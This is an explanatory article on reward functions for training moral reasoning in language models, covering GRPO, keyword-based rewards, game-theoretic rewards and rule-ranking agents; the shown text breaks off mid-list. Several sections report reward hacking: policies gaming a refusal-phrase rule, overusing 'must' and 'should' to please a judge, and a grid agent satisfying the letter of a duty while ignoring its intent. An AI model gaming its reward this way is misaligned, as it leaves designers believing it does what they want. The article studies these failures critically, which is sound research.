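# Reward functions for moral reasoning in language models

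## What does it mean to reward moral reasoning?

A reward function for moral reasoning is a rule or a model that scores what a language model writes about a moral question. Training then makes the language model more likely to write the kinds of answers that scored high. This is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to improve its score. Language-model developers widely adopted it as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Since late 2024, developers have also relied on reinforcement learning to train models in mathematics and programming, where a short program can check the result.

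Few experiments have applied the method to moral questions, and most of those used small models. Much of what researchers know about rewards therefore comes from other subjects, mainly mathematics. Most of the difficulty in rewarding moral reasoning comes from the difference between moral dilemmas and math problems.

### The training loop

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a cycle in which the policy generates several answers to each question, training adjusts it towards the answers that score well, and the process repeats, often with the same questions. The policy can improve without being shown a perfect answer, as long as it sometimes writes a better one than usual, because training makes that kind of answer more common.

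To turn scores into adjustments, many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well the policy would normally do on a question. GRPO replaces that network with an average. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, the reward function scores them all, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's mean, measured in standard deviations:

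A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, m is the mean reward of its group and s is the group's standard deviation. Suppose an evaluator marks four answers out of ten:

- Rewards: 8, 2, 2, 0
- Mean: 12 / 4 = 3. Standard deviation: √((25 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4) = 3
- Advantages: +1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1.00

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero changes nothing. The two middle answers earned some marks, but training makes them less likely because they scored below their group's mean. If all four had scored 8, the policy would have learned nothing from them. The standard deviation would also have been zero, so implementations avoid dividing by it; *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the update step, sets a small minimum for the divisor. The full GRPO objective also limits the size of each update and penalises the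 policy for moving far from a reference version of itself.

In the basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so a careless sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the good ones. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version that scores each step of a solution separately, which requires a reward model that can tell good steps from bad ones.

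Dividing by the standard deviation can turn small, noisy differences in score into large advantages. If four answers have rewards of 5.1, 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9, the top one gets an advantage of +1.41, nearly as much as the answer that won by six marks in the first example, although a gap of 0.1 may be only noise in the evaluator's scoring. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) dropped the division in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind experiment on moral argument, because it biases training towards prompts whose answers get similar scores. They subtracted only the average of the other answers, which would give 6.67 for the first winner and 0.13 for the second. Lambert points out that hard questions on which only one or two answers succeed also have a low spread, so they count for less without the division, though the model may have most to learn from them.

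The loop works well when the score is reliable. Using 64 answers per question, *DeepSeekMath* raised a model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder competition problems of MATH. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proved that GRPO is asymptotically as good as an ideal version that knows the policy's expected reward at every stage. This guarantee concerns the reward that developers supply, so if that reward measures the wrong thing, GRPO will efficiently train the model toward the wrong goal.

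### Why dilemmas rarely have an answer key

Lambert gives the example of asking for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match. For code, the program runs tests. Even a request to explain an economic concept has no such check, since someone has to judge whether the explanation is clear and complete.

Moral questions are harder still. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) argue that clearly labelled examples of moral behaviour are often impossible to obtain, because people dispute the values themselves and a verdict on the same act can change with the person giving it, the time and the context. Another reason they give is that moral preferences have many dimensions, which makes them difficult to state precisely enough for a computer.

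MoralChoice, a collection of scenarios used in several moral experiments, has a low-ambiguity part, where human annotators agreed on the better action, and a high-ambiguity part, where they did not. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used this distinction in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*. They trained one policy on mathematics, safety and moral scenarios together, with a rule-based check for questions with an unambiguous answer and a language model as judge for the open dilemmas.

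In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found evidence against their initial expectation that a moral reward must leave room for many different good answers. They scored answers to moral dilemmas with expert-written criteria. In the cases they plotted, high-scoring moral answers were closer together in meaning than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems. The best of the ordinary reward-maximising methods also beat the one method designed to keep answers varied, though plain GRPO did worse than that method. The clustering may result as much from the criteria as from the nature of morality, because requiring the same considerations in every answer will make high-scoring answers similar even where thoughtful people disagree.

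### Three frameworks and a wounded soldier

Designers can get an answer key by choosing a moral framework, a general account of what makes acts right. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most good. Deontology holds that people have obligations, and that there are things they should never do, even for a good result. Virtue ethics is about what kind of person one should be, and it judges an act by the character it shows. Once the designers choose a framework, many dilemmas have an answer, but that answer is correct only according to the framework.

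An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, built a dataset on this idea called Moral-Reason-QA. For each of the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios from MoralChoice, it records which of two possible actions each of the three frameworks supports. Human annotators had vetted the scenarios, but a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, supplied the framework labels. An and Du instructed it to reason from one framework at a time and then choose an action.

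In one scenario, you are in a war zone facing a wounded enemy combatant who cannot fight now but will soon be able to unless you act. You can kill the combatant or refuse. The utilitarian label is to kill, while the deontological and virtue labels are to refuse. Even these labels are debatable, since a utilitarian might well refuse, arguing that armies that stop sparing the wounded cause more suffering in the long run.

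The four answers below are invented. Each responds to this scenario, and the policy's designers want deontological reasoning.

- P: "I refuse to kill the enemy combatant. A soldier who is hurt and cannot lift a weapon threatens nobody at this moment. The danger comes later, and I can meet it by taking the rifle away and holding the soldier prisoner. If I lay there wounded, I would want the other side to spare me, and I cannot ask that of them while I shoot people in the same state."
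- Q: "I refuse to kill the enemy combatant. Duty, obligation, rights, dignity, principle, moral law, categorical imperative."
- R: "I kill the enemy combatant. Duty, obligation, rights, dignity, principle, moral law, categorical imperative."
- S: "I refuse to kill the enemy combatant. Duty has nothing to do with it. I just don't feel like shooting anyone today."

"Categorical imperative" is the philosopher Immanuel Kant's term for the demand to act only on rules that one could want everyone to follow. The last sentence of P comes close to this idea without using any of the seven terms. Q and R use all seven but give no argument, and they reach opposite decisions. S reaches the decision that the deontological label calls for but rejects the kind of reason a deontologist would give. A teacher marking for deontological reasoning would rank P well above the others.

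### Rewarding the choice or the reasoning

An action-level reward depends only on the option chosen. If refusing earns 1 and killing earns 0, then P, Q and S each earn 1 and R earns 0. In a group of these four, GRPO gives P, Q and S an advantage of +0.58 each and gives R an advantage of −1.73. The policy learns to refuse, but the reward does not favor arguing as P does over reciting terms or shrugging.

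A reasoning-level reward depends on the written reasoning. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) compares it with a reward for actions in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or betray each other. In one condition, the policy receives the game's payoff plus a moral score for its moves. In another, it receives the payoff plus half of a reasoning score from 0 to 4, assigned by a language model judge. The judge considers whether the reasoning fits the deontological framework, how good it is and whether it supports the action, and penalises attempts to game the score. Nobody had checked this judge against human moral judgments, so a high score means only that the reasoning satisfied the judge.

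Designers can also reward both the reasoning and the action, or only the reasoning. An and Du add a reward for framework-specific words to a reward for the labelled action. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reward only the quality of the argument, hypothesizing that a model that argues better will judge better.

Rewarding only the choice has drawbacks. With two options, a policy that guesses at random earns the full action-level reward about half the time, and a correct choice gives little information about how the policy will choose in a new situation. An and Du object that training on outputs alone also makes it harder to interpret how a model arrived at its decision. But reasoning is much harder to score than a choice between A and B, and rewarding it gives the policy many more ways to raise its score without reasoning better. A reasoning-level reward also scores only the text, not the process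 that produced the decision, and a model can write a good justification for a choice that it made on other grounds.

### Missed nuance and reward hacking

Every reward in this field is a proxy for what the designers want, and it can diverge from that goal in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Missed nuance occurs when a reward doesn't reflect a morally relevant difference between answers. The action-level reward above misses the difference between P and Q. This is a property of the reward, so it holds even if no policy ever writes anything like Q. Designers can check for missed nuance before training by scoring a few contrasting answers and comparing the results with their own ranking.

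Reward hacking happens during training, when a policy raises its proxy reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward is meant to measure. Tennant and colleagues similarly define it as learning a misaligned policy through an approximate reward. Detecting it requires training a policy and then testing it with a measure other than the reward.

Wang and colleagues deliberately tested a flawed reward. For their open-ended safety prompts, they replaced the judge with a pattern-matching rule that gave full marks to any answer containing a stock refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry". A policy trained with GRPO soon earned nearly perfect rewards but did badly when a rigorous judge assessed the same behaviour. The rule could not distinguish a considered refusal from an empty apology, and training led the policy to exploit that flaw.

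Other cases are less clear, because whether a policy has hacked its reward depends on what the designers meant the reward to measure, and in moral training they do not always say. In the experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the policy came to use "must" and "should" far more, and the reward favoured those words more than any other stylistic feature the researchers tracked. The policy's accuracy on a test that asks for the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. This looks like reward hacking if the reward was meant to measure sound moral judgment. That is less certain if it was meant to measure only persuasive, well-made argument, because before training the judge agreed with human raters in 78.5% of the comparisons on which it reached a stable preference.

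### Four ways to compute the score

An and Du concede that their keyword-based reward "may not fully capture moral nuance" and name three alternatives: structured representations of moral goals, metrics sensitive to meaning, and learned evaluators. Together with keyword-based rewards, these make four families of reward functions.

| Family | What the score depends on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
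| Keywords | Which words from a list occur in the text | Whether the words form an argument, or whether the writer denies them |
| Formal goals | Whether the answer satisfies goals that the designers wrote as explicit rules | Any consideration that the designers did not write down |
| Semantic metrics | How close the answer is in meaning to a model answer | The merits of a good answer that takes a different line |
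| Learned evaluators | What a trained model has picked up from examples, preferences or instructions | Distinctions that its training and instructions did not teach it |

Tennant and colleagues arrange approaches to machine morality along a line from explicit rules to pure learning, and the families fit on it. Keywords and formal goals belong near the explicit end. Anyone can inspect the standard there, but rules are hard to define for open-ended situations and may contradict one another. A rule against causing harm, for example, needs a definition of harm, and the wounded soldier shows how quickly that becomes contentious. Learned evaluators belong towards the other end. They can learn preferences that people find hard to put into words, but there is no guarantee about what they have learned. Semantic metrics fall in between, since a person chooses the model answer and a trained network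 usually measures the distance to it.

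## How do keyword rewards work, and what have they achieved?

Designers might reward deontological reasoning by listing keywords such as "duty" and "rights" and having a short program look for them in everything the policy writes. An and Du built a reward of this kind for MoralReason, which they released in November 2025 and published in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. They wanted the policy to use a given moral framework, such as utilitarianism, in its reasoning as well as its decisions.

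### The training set-up

Besides the labels, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a passage of reasoning for each framework in each scenario, which gives Moral-Reason-QA 2,040 entries. The frameworks usually agree. In one scenario, a police officer faces an armed abuser who is threatening to kill someone and ignores orders to drop the weapon, and the label for all three frameworks is to shoot. A scenario like this cannot show which framework a policy follows, so An and Du kept only the 171 scenarios in which the labels differ. They trained on the first 119 and tested on the last 50.

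They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with about four billion parameters, as the policy. They first fine-tuned it on examples drawn equally from the three frameworks, to teach it to write its reasoning before its decision. They then ran GRPO three times from this same fine-tuned model, once per framework, for up to 150 steps with four answers in each group. The test prompt presented the dilemma and asked for the most appropriate action without mentioning a framework, so any change in the choices had to come from training.

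### Scoring the four answers

The total reward is the sum of an action-level reward and a keyword reward. The action-level part is:

- +3 if the policy chooses the option that carries the framework's label
- −1 if it chooses the other option
- −3 if a rule-based program cannot extract a clear decision from the answer

The keyword part depends on n, the number of different listed words that occur in the reasoning:

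keyword reward = min(0.3 × n, 2.0)

Repeating a word earns nothing extra, and the seventh different word takes the answer to the cap.

The paper refers readers to an appendix for the word lists, but the published versions do not include it. The An and Du project page gives only "utility, duty, virtue" as example concepts. To score the four answers about the wounded soldier, we assume that the deontological list consists of the seven terms in Q and R and that capitalization does not matter.

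| Answer | Decision | Listed terms | Action | Keywords | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: argues for sparing the soldier | Refuse | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | −0.05 |
| Q: recites the terms | Refuse | 7 | 3 | 2.0 | 5.0 | +1.36 |
| R: recites the terms | Kill | 7 | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.46 |
| S: rejects duty as a reason | Refuse | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 3.3 | +0.16 |

Training on this group would make Q much more likely and P slightly less likely, even though P is the only answer that contains an argument. With the action-level reward alone, P would have had an advantage of +0.58, so adding a reward for reasoning stops training from reinforcing it. S scores higher than P because it contains the keyword "duty", in the sentence "Duty has nothing to do with it." A longer keyword list might match a word or two in P, but Q would still reach the cap.

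### What the cap prevents

An and Du chose the cap deliberately. They argue that the keyword reward "cannot induce superficial alignment", meaning reasoning full of the right words followed by the wrong decision. This is true when two answers make different choices, because R can never outweigh P. An answer with the labelled choice earns at least 3.0, and an answer with the other choice earns at most 1.0.

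But all four answers in a group may make the same choice, and the action-level reward then cancels out of their advantages. Suppose that all four answers kill the soldier and contain 0, 2, 4 and 7 listed terms:

- Rewards: −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 1.0
- Mean: −0.05. Standard deviation: 0.74
- Advantages: −1.28, −0.47, +0.34, +1.42

An and Du do not discuss this case, but the numbers follow from their formula and the usual GRPO advantage. The policy learns to justify killing the soldier in deontological language, which is the superficial alignment that the cap was meant to prevent. If all four answers refuse instead, the advantages do not change, and the policy again learns vocabulary.

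Making the keyword reward smaller would not help. At 0.03 per word with a cap of 0.2, the four rewards become −1.00, −0.94, −0.88 and −0.80, but the advantages do not change, because dividing by the standard deviation scales the smaller differences back up. The weight would matter if the designers dropped that division, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did. They could also give the keyword reward only to answers that make the labelled choice. The policy would then learn nothing from a group of four wrong answers, though it would still learn to use the rewarded words when all four were right.

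This happens more often as the policy's choices become more consistent. If it picks each option half the time, one in eight groups of four will be unanimous. If it picks one option 90% of the time, about two in three will be. As training makes the policy more consistent, keywords alone determine what it learns from a growing share of its groups.

The keyword formula clearly misses nuance, and a policy could exploit it by reciting listed terms, but nobody has shown that the policy in MoralReason learned to do this. An and Du plot the action-level reward over training but not the keyword reward, and they do not count listed words in the answers before and after training.

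### What the experiment found

For each framework, An and Du report an alignment score between 0 and 1, calculated from the policy's choices on the 50 test scenarios. Each policy's three scores add up to 1.

| Policy | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian labels | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological labels | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
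| Trained on virtue labels | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |

Virtue training lowered the virtue score, so that run's best score was at the start. The utilitarian policy scored highest at the last step. The deontological policy peaked halfway, at step 75, and then declined. Its utilitarian score also rose a little, from 0.207 to 0.265.

So in two of the three runs, training on only 119 dilemmas changed how the policy decided others it had not been trained on. That is an achievement for such a small model and such a simple reward, but the experiment doesn't show what caused the change.

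An and Du report no run without the keyword reward, so it is unclear whether the keywords improved on the action-level reward alone, made no difference, or even held the policy back. The test also scored only decisions, not the reasoning that the keywords were meant to improve. The results therefore cannot support the abstract's claim that the policy came to "internalize" a framework.

The choice of checkpoint also inflates the scores. An and Du tested the policy repeatedly during training and reported its best score on the same 50 scenarios. Any peak score is partly luck, and choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of scenarios would have removed this bias. The problem matters most for the deontological run, whose peak score did not last.

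### How large the gains were

It is tempting to read the rise from 0.207 to 0.657 as a gain of 45 percentage points in deontological decisions. The alignment score does not work like that. An and Du start with a raw score for each framework, which is roughly the share of scenarios in which the policy chooses that framework's option. They then put the three raw scores through a softmax, a function that turns a set of numbers into shares of a whole:

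alignment score of f = exp(s_f / τ) / (sum of exp(s / τ) over all three frameworks)

Here s_f is the raw score for framework f, and τ is the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the softmax exaggerates differences between the raw scores. An and Du do not give the temperature, but it cannot have been 1, because then even a policy with a raw score of 1 for utilitarianism and 0 for the other two frameworks would get only e / (e + 2) = 0.576 for utilitarianism. To produce scores of 0.964 and 0.014 for the same policy, the temperature must have been about 0.24 or lower.

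The published scores also put a limit on how far the deontological policy moved. In scenarios where the utilitarian and deontological labels agree, a choice adds the same amount to both raw scores, so the gap between the two comes entirely from scenarios where they conflict. That gap is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the alignment scores:

- Utilitarian run: ln(0.964 / 0.014) = 4.23
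- Deontological run: ln(0.657 / 0.265) = 0.91

The second gap is about 21% of the first. Even if the utilitarian policy chose the utilitarian option in every conflict, the deontological policy favoured its own option by at most about 21 points, or roughly 61% to 39%. The deontological score therefore more than tripled during training, while the share of deontological choices rose from 50% to at most about 61%. This calculation assumes that An and Du used one temperature throughout and that each framework supports exactly one option per scenario. Based on their label counts, the second assumption holds for almost all scenarios.

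The same method shows that, before training, the model chose the virtue option over the utilitarian one in at most 64% of the scenarios where those labels conflict. It therefore had plenty of room to improve, which casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that virtue training failed because the model already favoured virtue-based reasoning.

A model can also get a high virtue score without reasoning about character. The paper's label counts and correlations imply that the utilitarian label differs from the other two in about 99 of the 171 scenarios, the deontological label in about 55 and the virtue ethics label in only about 17. A policy that tends to pick the option two frameworks support will therefore get a high virtue score.

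The utilitarian result may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the model learned to choose the second option or the more drastic one. By the same figures, the utilitarian and deontological labels conflict in about 154 scenarios, and the utilitarian label belongs to the second option in about 132 of them. In the examples that An and Du print, the first option is to hold back (refuse to kill, refuse to assist a suicide, keep giving orders) and the second is to act. They do not mention shuffling the options. A model with either tendency would look utilitarian in about 86% of these conflicts, and because the temperature is unknown, a score of 0.964 does not rule this out. Reversing the order of the options at test time would distinguish a tendency to choose the second option from utilitarian judgment, and reading the model's written reasoning might help identify a tendency to choose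 the more drastic one.

### Lessons from moral dictionaries

Psychologists were counting moral words long before anyone used them to train a language model, and they have documented the method's problems. Most of this work relies on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The Moral Foundations Dictionary lists words for each foundation, and a program counts how often words from each list appear in a text.

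The people who compile such lists disagree about which words belong in them. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of the Moral Foundations Dictionary, with nearly 600, just over 2,000 and about 3,200 words. Fewer than half the words in the first version appear in the second, and 89.5% of the words in the third appear in neither of the others. The same word can also indicate different things on different lists. "Duty" would fit on a list of deontological words, but *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* notes that the Moral Foundations Dictionary treats it as a sign of concern for authority. A soldier could use the word to explain either obeying an officer's order to kill or refusing it on principle.

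Adding keywords to a list catches more relevant text but also more false matches. Wang and Inbar (2020), in *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites*, give the example of "happ*", which is meant to match "happy" and "happiness" but also matches "happened". A deontological list has the same problem with "right", which can appear in "human right" or "right now".

Even a correctly spelled match may have the wrong meaning. In *Moral Expressions in 280 Characters or Less*, van Vliet (2021) hand-labelled 300 Brexit tweets by British members of parliament and found that the third version of the dictionary agreed with those labels 66% of the time. One problem was that the dictionary counted "faith" and "lords" as signs of sanctity, when in these tweets "faith" meant trust in people and "lords" meant members of the House of Lords. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child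 language development* reports a similar problem in recordings of children's speech, where "dirty" counts as moral degradation although the children are mostly talking about dirt.

Negation is a more serious problem for a reward. *Under renovation*, a study of moral language on Reddit, points out that a word count does not reveal whether a writer supports or rejects the idea behind the word. The study therefore measured only whether a moral foundation came up, and merged the words for virtues with those for vices. That is not enough for a moral reward, because its designers want the policy to reason from duty, and an answer can mention duty and dismiss it, as Answer S does.

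Describing a view without endorsing it causes the same confusion. A good deontological answer might set out the utilitarian case for killing the soldier, citing consequences and total suffering, before rejecting it. That answer would score well on a list of utilitarian keywords. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which applies word lists to explanations of moral judgments, notes a further problem with hedges. The meaning of a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but..." is spread over several words, so a list of single words captures only part of it.

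Some moral reasoning, like P's, uses no moral vocabulary. This may be the normal case, since *MFTCXplain* (2025) cites research showing that explicitly moral language is uncommon in everyday interactions, and that its link with people's moral concerns varies across moral foundations. More advanced methods still have this difficulty. When *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) tested language models on finding the demands in moralizing texts, 43 of the 51 demands they missed were implicit. The models also made errors with irony and negated demands.

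Longer texts match more words simply because they are longer. Nguyen and colleagues found that text length correlated with the number of matches at 0.59, 0.72 and 0.98 for the three dictionaries. Dividing by length removed the effect, but An and Du's formula does not include this step, so padding an answer can raise its score until it reaches the cap. A single word can also decide the result. In one 140-word post, the only evidence of concern for authority was the word "refuse", which is also the first word of P, Q and S.

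The subject of a dilemma affects the vocabulary too. The psychologist Melissa Wheeler and her colleague Simon Laham asked people to justify their condemnation of various acts. People tended to cite the consequences for the victim when condemning bullying, and a moral rule when condemning unconventional sexual practices. The same person may sound like a utilitarian on one topic and a deontologist on another, so the framework words in an answer partly reflect the topic of the question. GRPO reduces this problem because it compares answers to the same prompt, but a policy trained to use deontological words everywhere will use them even in dilemmas where few people would.

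All of these errors occurred in texts whose writers were not trying to raise their keyword counts. When a policy is trained on those counts, each update makes high-scoring text more likely, so an error that affects a few tweets in a hundred may come to affect most of what the policy writes.

### Why use keywords at all?

Researchers still count words, partly because it is easy, although dictionaries are much less precise than language models trained for the task (*Beyond Human Judgment*, 2025). In *Dictionaries and distributions*, Garten, Hoover and colleagues call word counting "both simple and effective" before proposing an alternative. Counting gives the same text the same score every time. It also needs no training data or second model, which saves considerable resources for a small laboratory that has to score thousands of answers during a training run.

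Another reason is that anyone can read the list and correct it, whereas a similar error in a learned evaluator can't be fixed by deleting a word. After finding the trouble with "faith" and "lords", van Vliet checked every tweet that contained them, deleted both words and added some terms specific to Brexit. On a fresh sample of 200 tweets, the revised list agreed with two human coders in between 75% and 81% of cases, while the coders agreed with each other in a little over 85%.

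An and Du give a third reason, which is specific to reinforcement learning. When all four answers make the same choice, a reward for the decision alone gives the policy no training signal. Keywords make the rewards for these answers differ, so training can continue. But the policy learns only vocabulary from such groups, so the extra signal is useful only if answers with more of the listed words also tend to be better reasoned.

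That may well be true early in training. Some of a small base model's answers engage with the dilemma and others wander off topic, and the ones that engage probably contain more moral terms. Since a language model generates each word based on the words before it, writing "duty" may also lead it to discuss what the duty is. Once the policy can readily produce the terms, the connection weakens, and Q becomes the easier way to score. An and Du suggest adjusting the weights of the two rewards during training, which could mean starting with the keyword reward and phasing it out. But because GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, even a tiny keyword weight has the same effect as a large one in a unanimous group, so the weight would have to fall to zero.

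## Can moral goals be written down as formal rules?

A keyword reward measures vocabulary, which designers hope will accompany good reasoning. They can also write the moral goal itself as a formula and compute the reward from the policy's actions. This is easiest in a game, where every outcome is already a number.

### Two moral rewards for one game

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Both players move at the same time, and to defect means to betray the other player. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

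| Policy | Partner | Policy's points | Partner's points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Whatever the partner does, the policy gets one more point by defecting, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Tennant and colleagues replaced the policy's own points with a moral reward, which took one of two forms:

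- **Utilitarian:** the sum of both players' points in the round.
- **Deontological:** −3 if the policy defects on a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 for any other valid move.

The utilitarian reward always favours cooperation, which adds two points to the sum whether the partner cooperates or defects. The deontological reward favours cooperation only after the partner has cooperated. If the partner has just defected, it gives both moves 0, so the policy may cooperate or defect.

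The two rewards also differ in how they treat prolonged mutual defection. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the policy's previous move. A policy that defects in all ten rounds incurs the deontological penalty only once, in round two, because from then on the partner has always just defected. Its total is −3, against 0 for a policy that always cooperates. The utilitarian totals are 22 and 60 respectively, so only the utilitarian reward reflects the continuing damage.

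Turning a prohibition into a number creates a further problem. Knoks and Slavkovik point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that good and bad come in degrees, while right and wrong do not. Rewards always come in degrees, so a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty for wrongdoing. Suppose designers add the policy's own points to the deontological penalty because they also want it to play well. Betraying a partner who keeps cooperating then earns 4 − 3 = 1, less than the 3 points for cooperating. But if the payoff for betrayal rises from 4 to 7 and the penalty stays the same, betrayal earns 4 and becomes the better move.

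Economists have a formula for yet another moral idea, asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They call an agent that gives this question some weight *homo moralis*. In its simplest form, the agent maximises:

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

Here x is the agent's move, y is the partner's move, π is the agent's points, and κ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the moral question counts. With the payoffs above, defecting on a cooperator yields 4 − 3κ and cooperating yields 3, so the agent cooperates once κ exceeds one third. This is close to the soldier's question at the end of Answer P about what the other side should do in the same position.

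*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used the *homo moralis* framework to calculate the best moves in a version of the game where one player moves first. It then used those moves as worked examples to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o, which shows that a formal goal can be used to produce training examples as well as a reward.

### From one game to others

Tennant and colleagues tested whether a moral reward could make a policy unlearn a selfish strategy. Over 1,000 episodes of training, they first rewarded the policy with its own points, which taught it to play selfishly, then switched to a moral reward at episode 500. The policy unlearned the selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to four other games with similar payoff tables.

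But the policies did worse when the researchers swapped the labels of the actions or the order of the payoff table. This suggests that the policies had partly learned which label to choose, much as the utilitarian policy in MoralReason may have learned to choose the second option. An and Du object that the test games resemble the training game and that the reward does not score reasoning. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* later added a judge's score to the same game.

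*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper, answers part of the objection about resemblance. Training only on numerical games, with no moral language, reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. This happened with iterated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a common pot, but not with two-player games of reciprocity. The difficulty of the games also had to match the model's ability. The choice of game therefore matters as well as the formula, and the prisoner's dilemma may be a poor game for teaching morality.

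### Reasons and their priorities

A single formula encodes one principle, but many situations involve several that conflict. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built an agent that explicitly ranks such principles. The agent consists of small neural networks and a reasoning program, not a language model. It moves around a grid to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People also use the bridge, and some people fall into the water and drown unless the agent pulls them out.

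The agent works with two default rules, which hold unless something overrides them:

- If there is a person on the bridge, do not push anyone off.
- If there is a person in the water, rescue them as fast as possible.

At each step, a program checks which facts hold and which rules apply. If no action satisfies both rules, the agent follows the higher-ranked one, which in these experiments is the duty to rescue. If it has not yet learned a ranking, it picks a rule at random to avoid getting stuck. In their survey of hybrid approaches, Tennant and colleagues recall a robot in Isaac Asimov's stories that left its human colleagues in danger because it stood still when moving either way risked breaking one of its laws.

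The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a program called the moral judge. When the agent neglects a duty, the judge returns the duty and the fact that creates it. The agent adds the rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rules it just acted on.

These rankings are not numerical, and the agent uses numbers only when it learns how to carry out each duty. One network receives a reward when the last person leaves the water. Another learns to recognise actions that push someone off the bridge, and a filter blocks any action that this network rates above 0.8. A third receives a reward of 1 for delivering the package. When a rescue is required, the rescue network takes control.

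Dargasz compared this agent with one that maximises a single sum:

total reward = delivery + w × (rescues − pushes)

An existing algorithm calculates the smallest weight w for which the best-scoring behaviour puts morality first. This was 0.53 from one fixed starting position but 3.56 across all positions, because an agent one step from its delivery point must still score higher by turning back for a drowning person. On a map with nine squares to a side instead of seven, the calculation exceeded its two-hour limit.

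In 1,000 test episodes for each agent, the results were:

| Agent | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | People pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked reasons | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Weighted sum | 874 | 874 | 0 |

The agent with the weighted sum had learned that it could wait for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It also learned where a person would fall in, and waited there. Dargasz regards this as overfitting because it depends on the timing and layout of one map. That is a fair point about the real world, but on this map the ranked agent pushed 44 people when waiting would have saved everyone.

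An agent with a fixed ranking also ignores probabilities. Dargasz placed the ranked agent in the dilemma 1,000 times, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the other person into the water. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent pushed 456 people and earned the rescue reward 761 times. At 30%, it pushed 450 and earned the reward only 413 times. Its priorities stayed the same even though rushing across the bridge now achieved much less. Dargasz considers this an advantage, because tiny changes in probability cannot reverse the agent's behaviour, but concedes that large changes should probably matter.

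### Keeping to the letter of the duty

The agent also followed one of its rules, not to push anyone off the bridge, in a way that its judge did not accept. Under the judge's cautious interpretation, the agent should not step onto the bridge while someone else was on it, and should stop moving if it was already there. But the training signal penalised only actual pushes, so the agent walked onto the occupied bridge and held back only when its next step would have hit the person.

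The agent disregarded the judge's objection because it already had the rule against pushing. Corrections could change its list of reasons, but not the reward that had taught it what counted as following those reasons.

If the reward was meant to stop the agent from pushing anyone, the agent did what its designer asked. If it was meant to enforce the judge's cautious standard, this was reward hacking, because the agent avoided every penalty while ignoring that standard. The ambiguity came from the wording of the duty. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), an earlier paper on the same kind of agent, stated the duty as waiting in front of the bridge, so stepping onto the bridge would have clearly violated it.

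Something similar happened with rescues. The judge wanted the agent to save whoever had fallen into the water first, but the reward came only when nobody was left in the water, so the agent started with the nearest person. If it pushed someone in on its way to a rescue, it saved that person first.

Dargasz chose this reward because rewarding each rescue would probably have led to worse behavior, with the agent pushing people into the water so that it could pull them out. As printed, the improved formula gives the reward whenever the water becomes empty. People who drown leave the map, so a death would also trigger the rescue reward. The program must contain a further condition, since the agent went without the reward in most episodes when drowning was likely. A rescue is hard to define exactly, even in a world with two duties and a few dozen squares.

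### Norms that unfold over time

Temporal logic gives designers a more precise way to state such duties. It adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The two duties on the bridge become:

- Always: the agent does not push anyone off the bridge.
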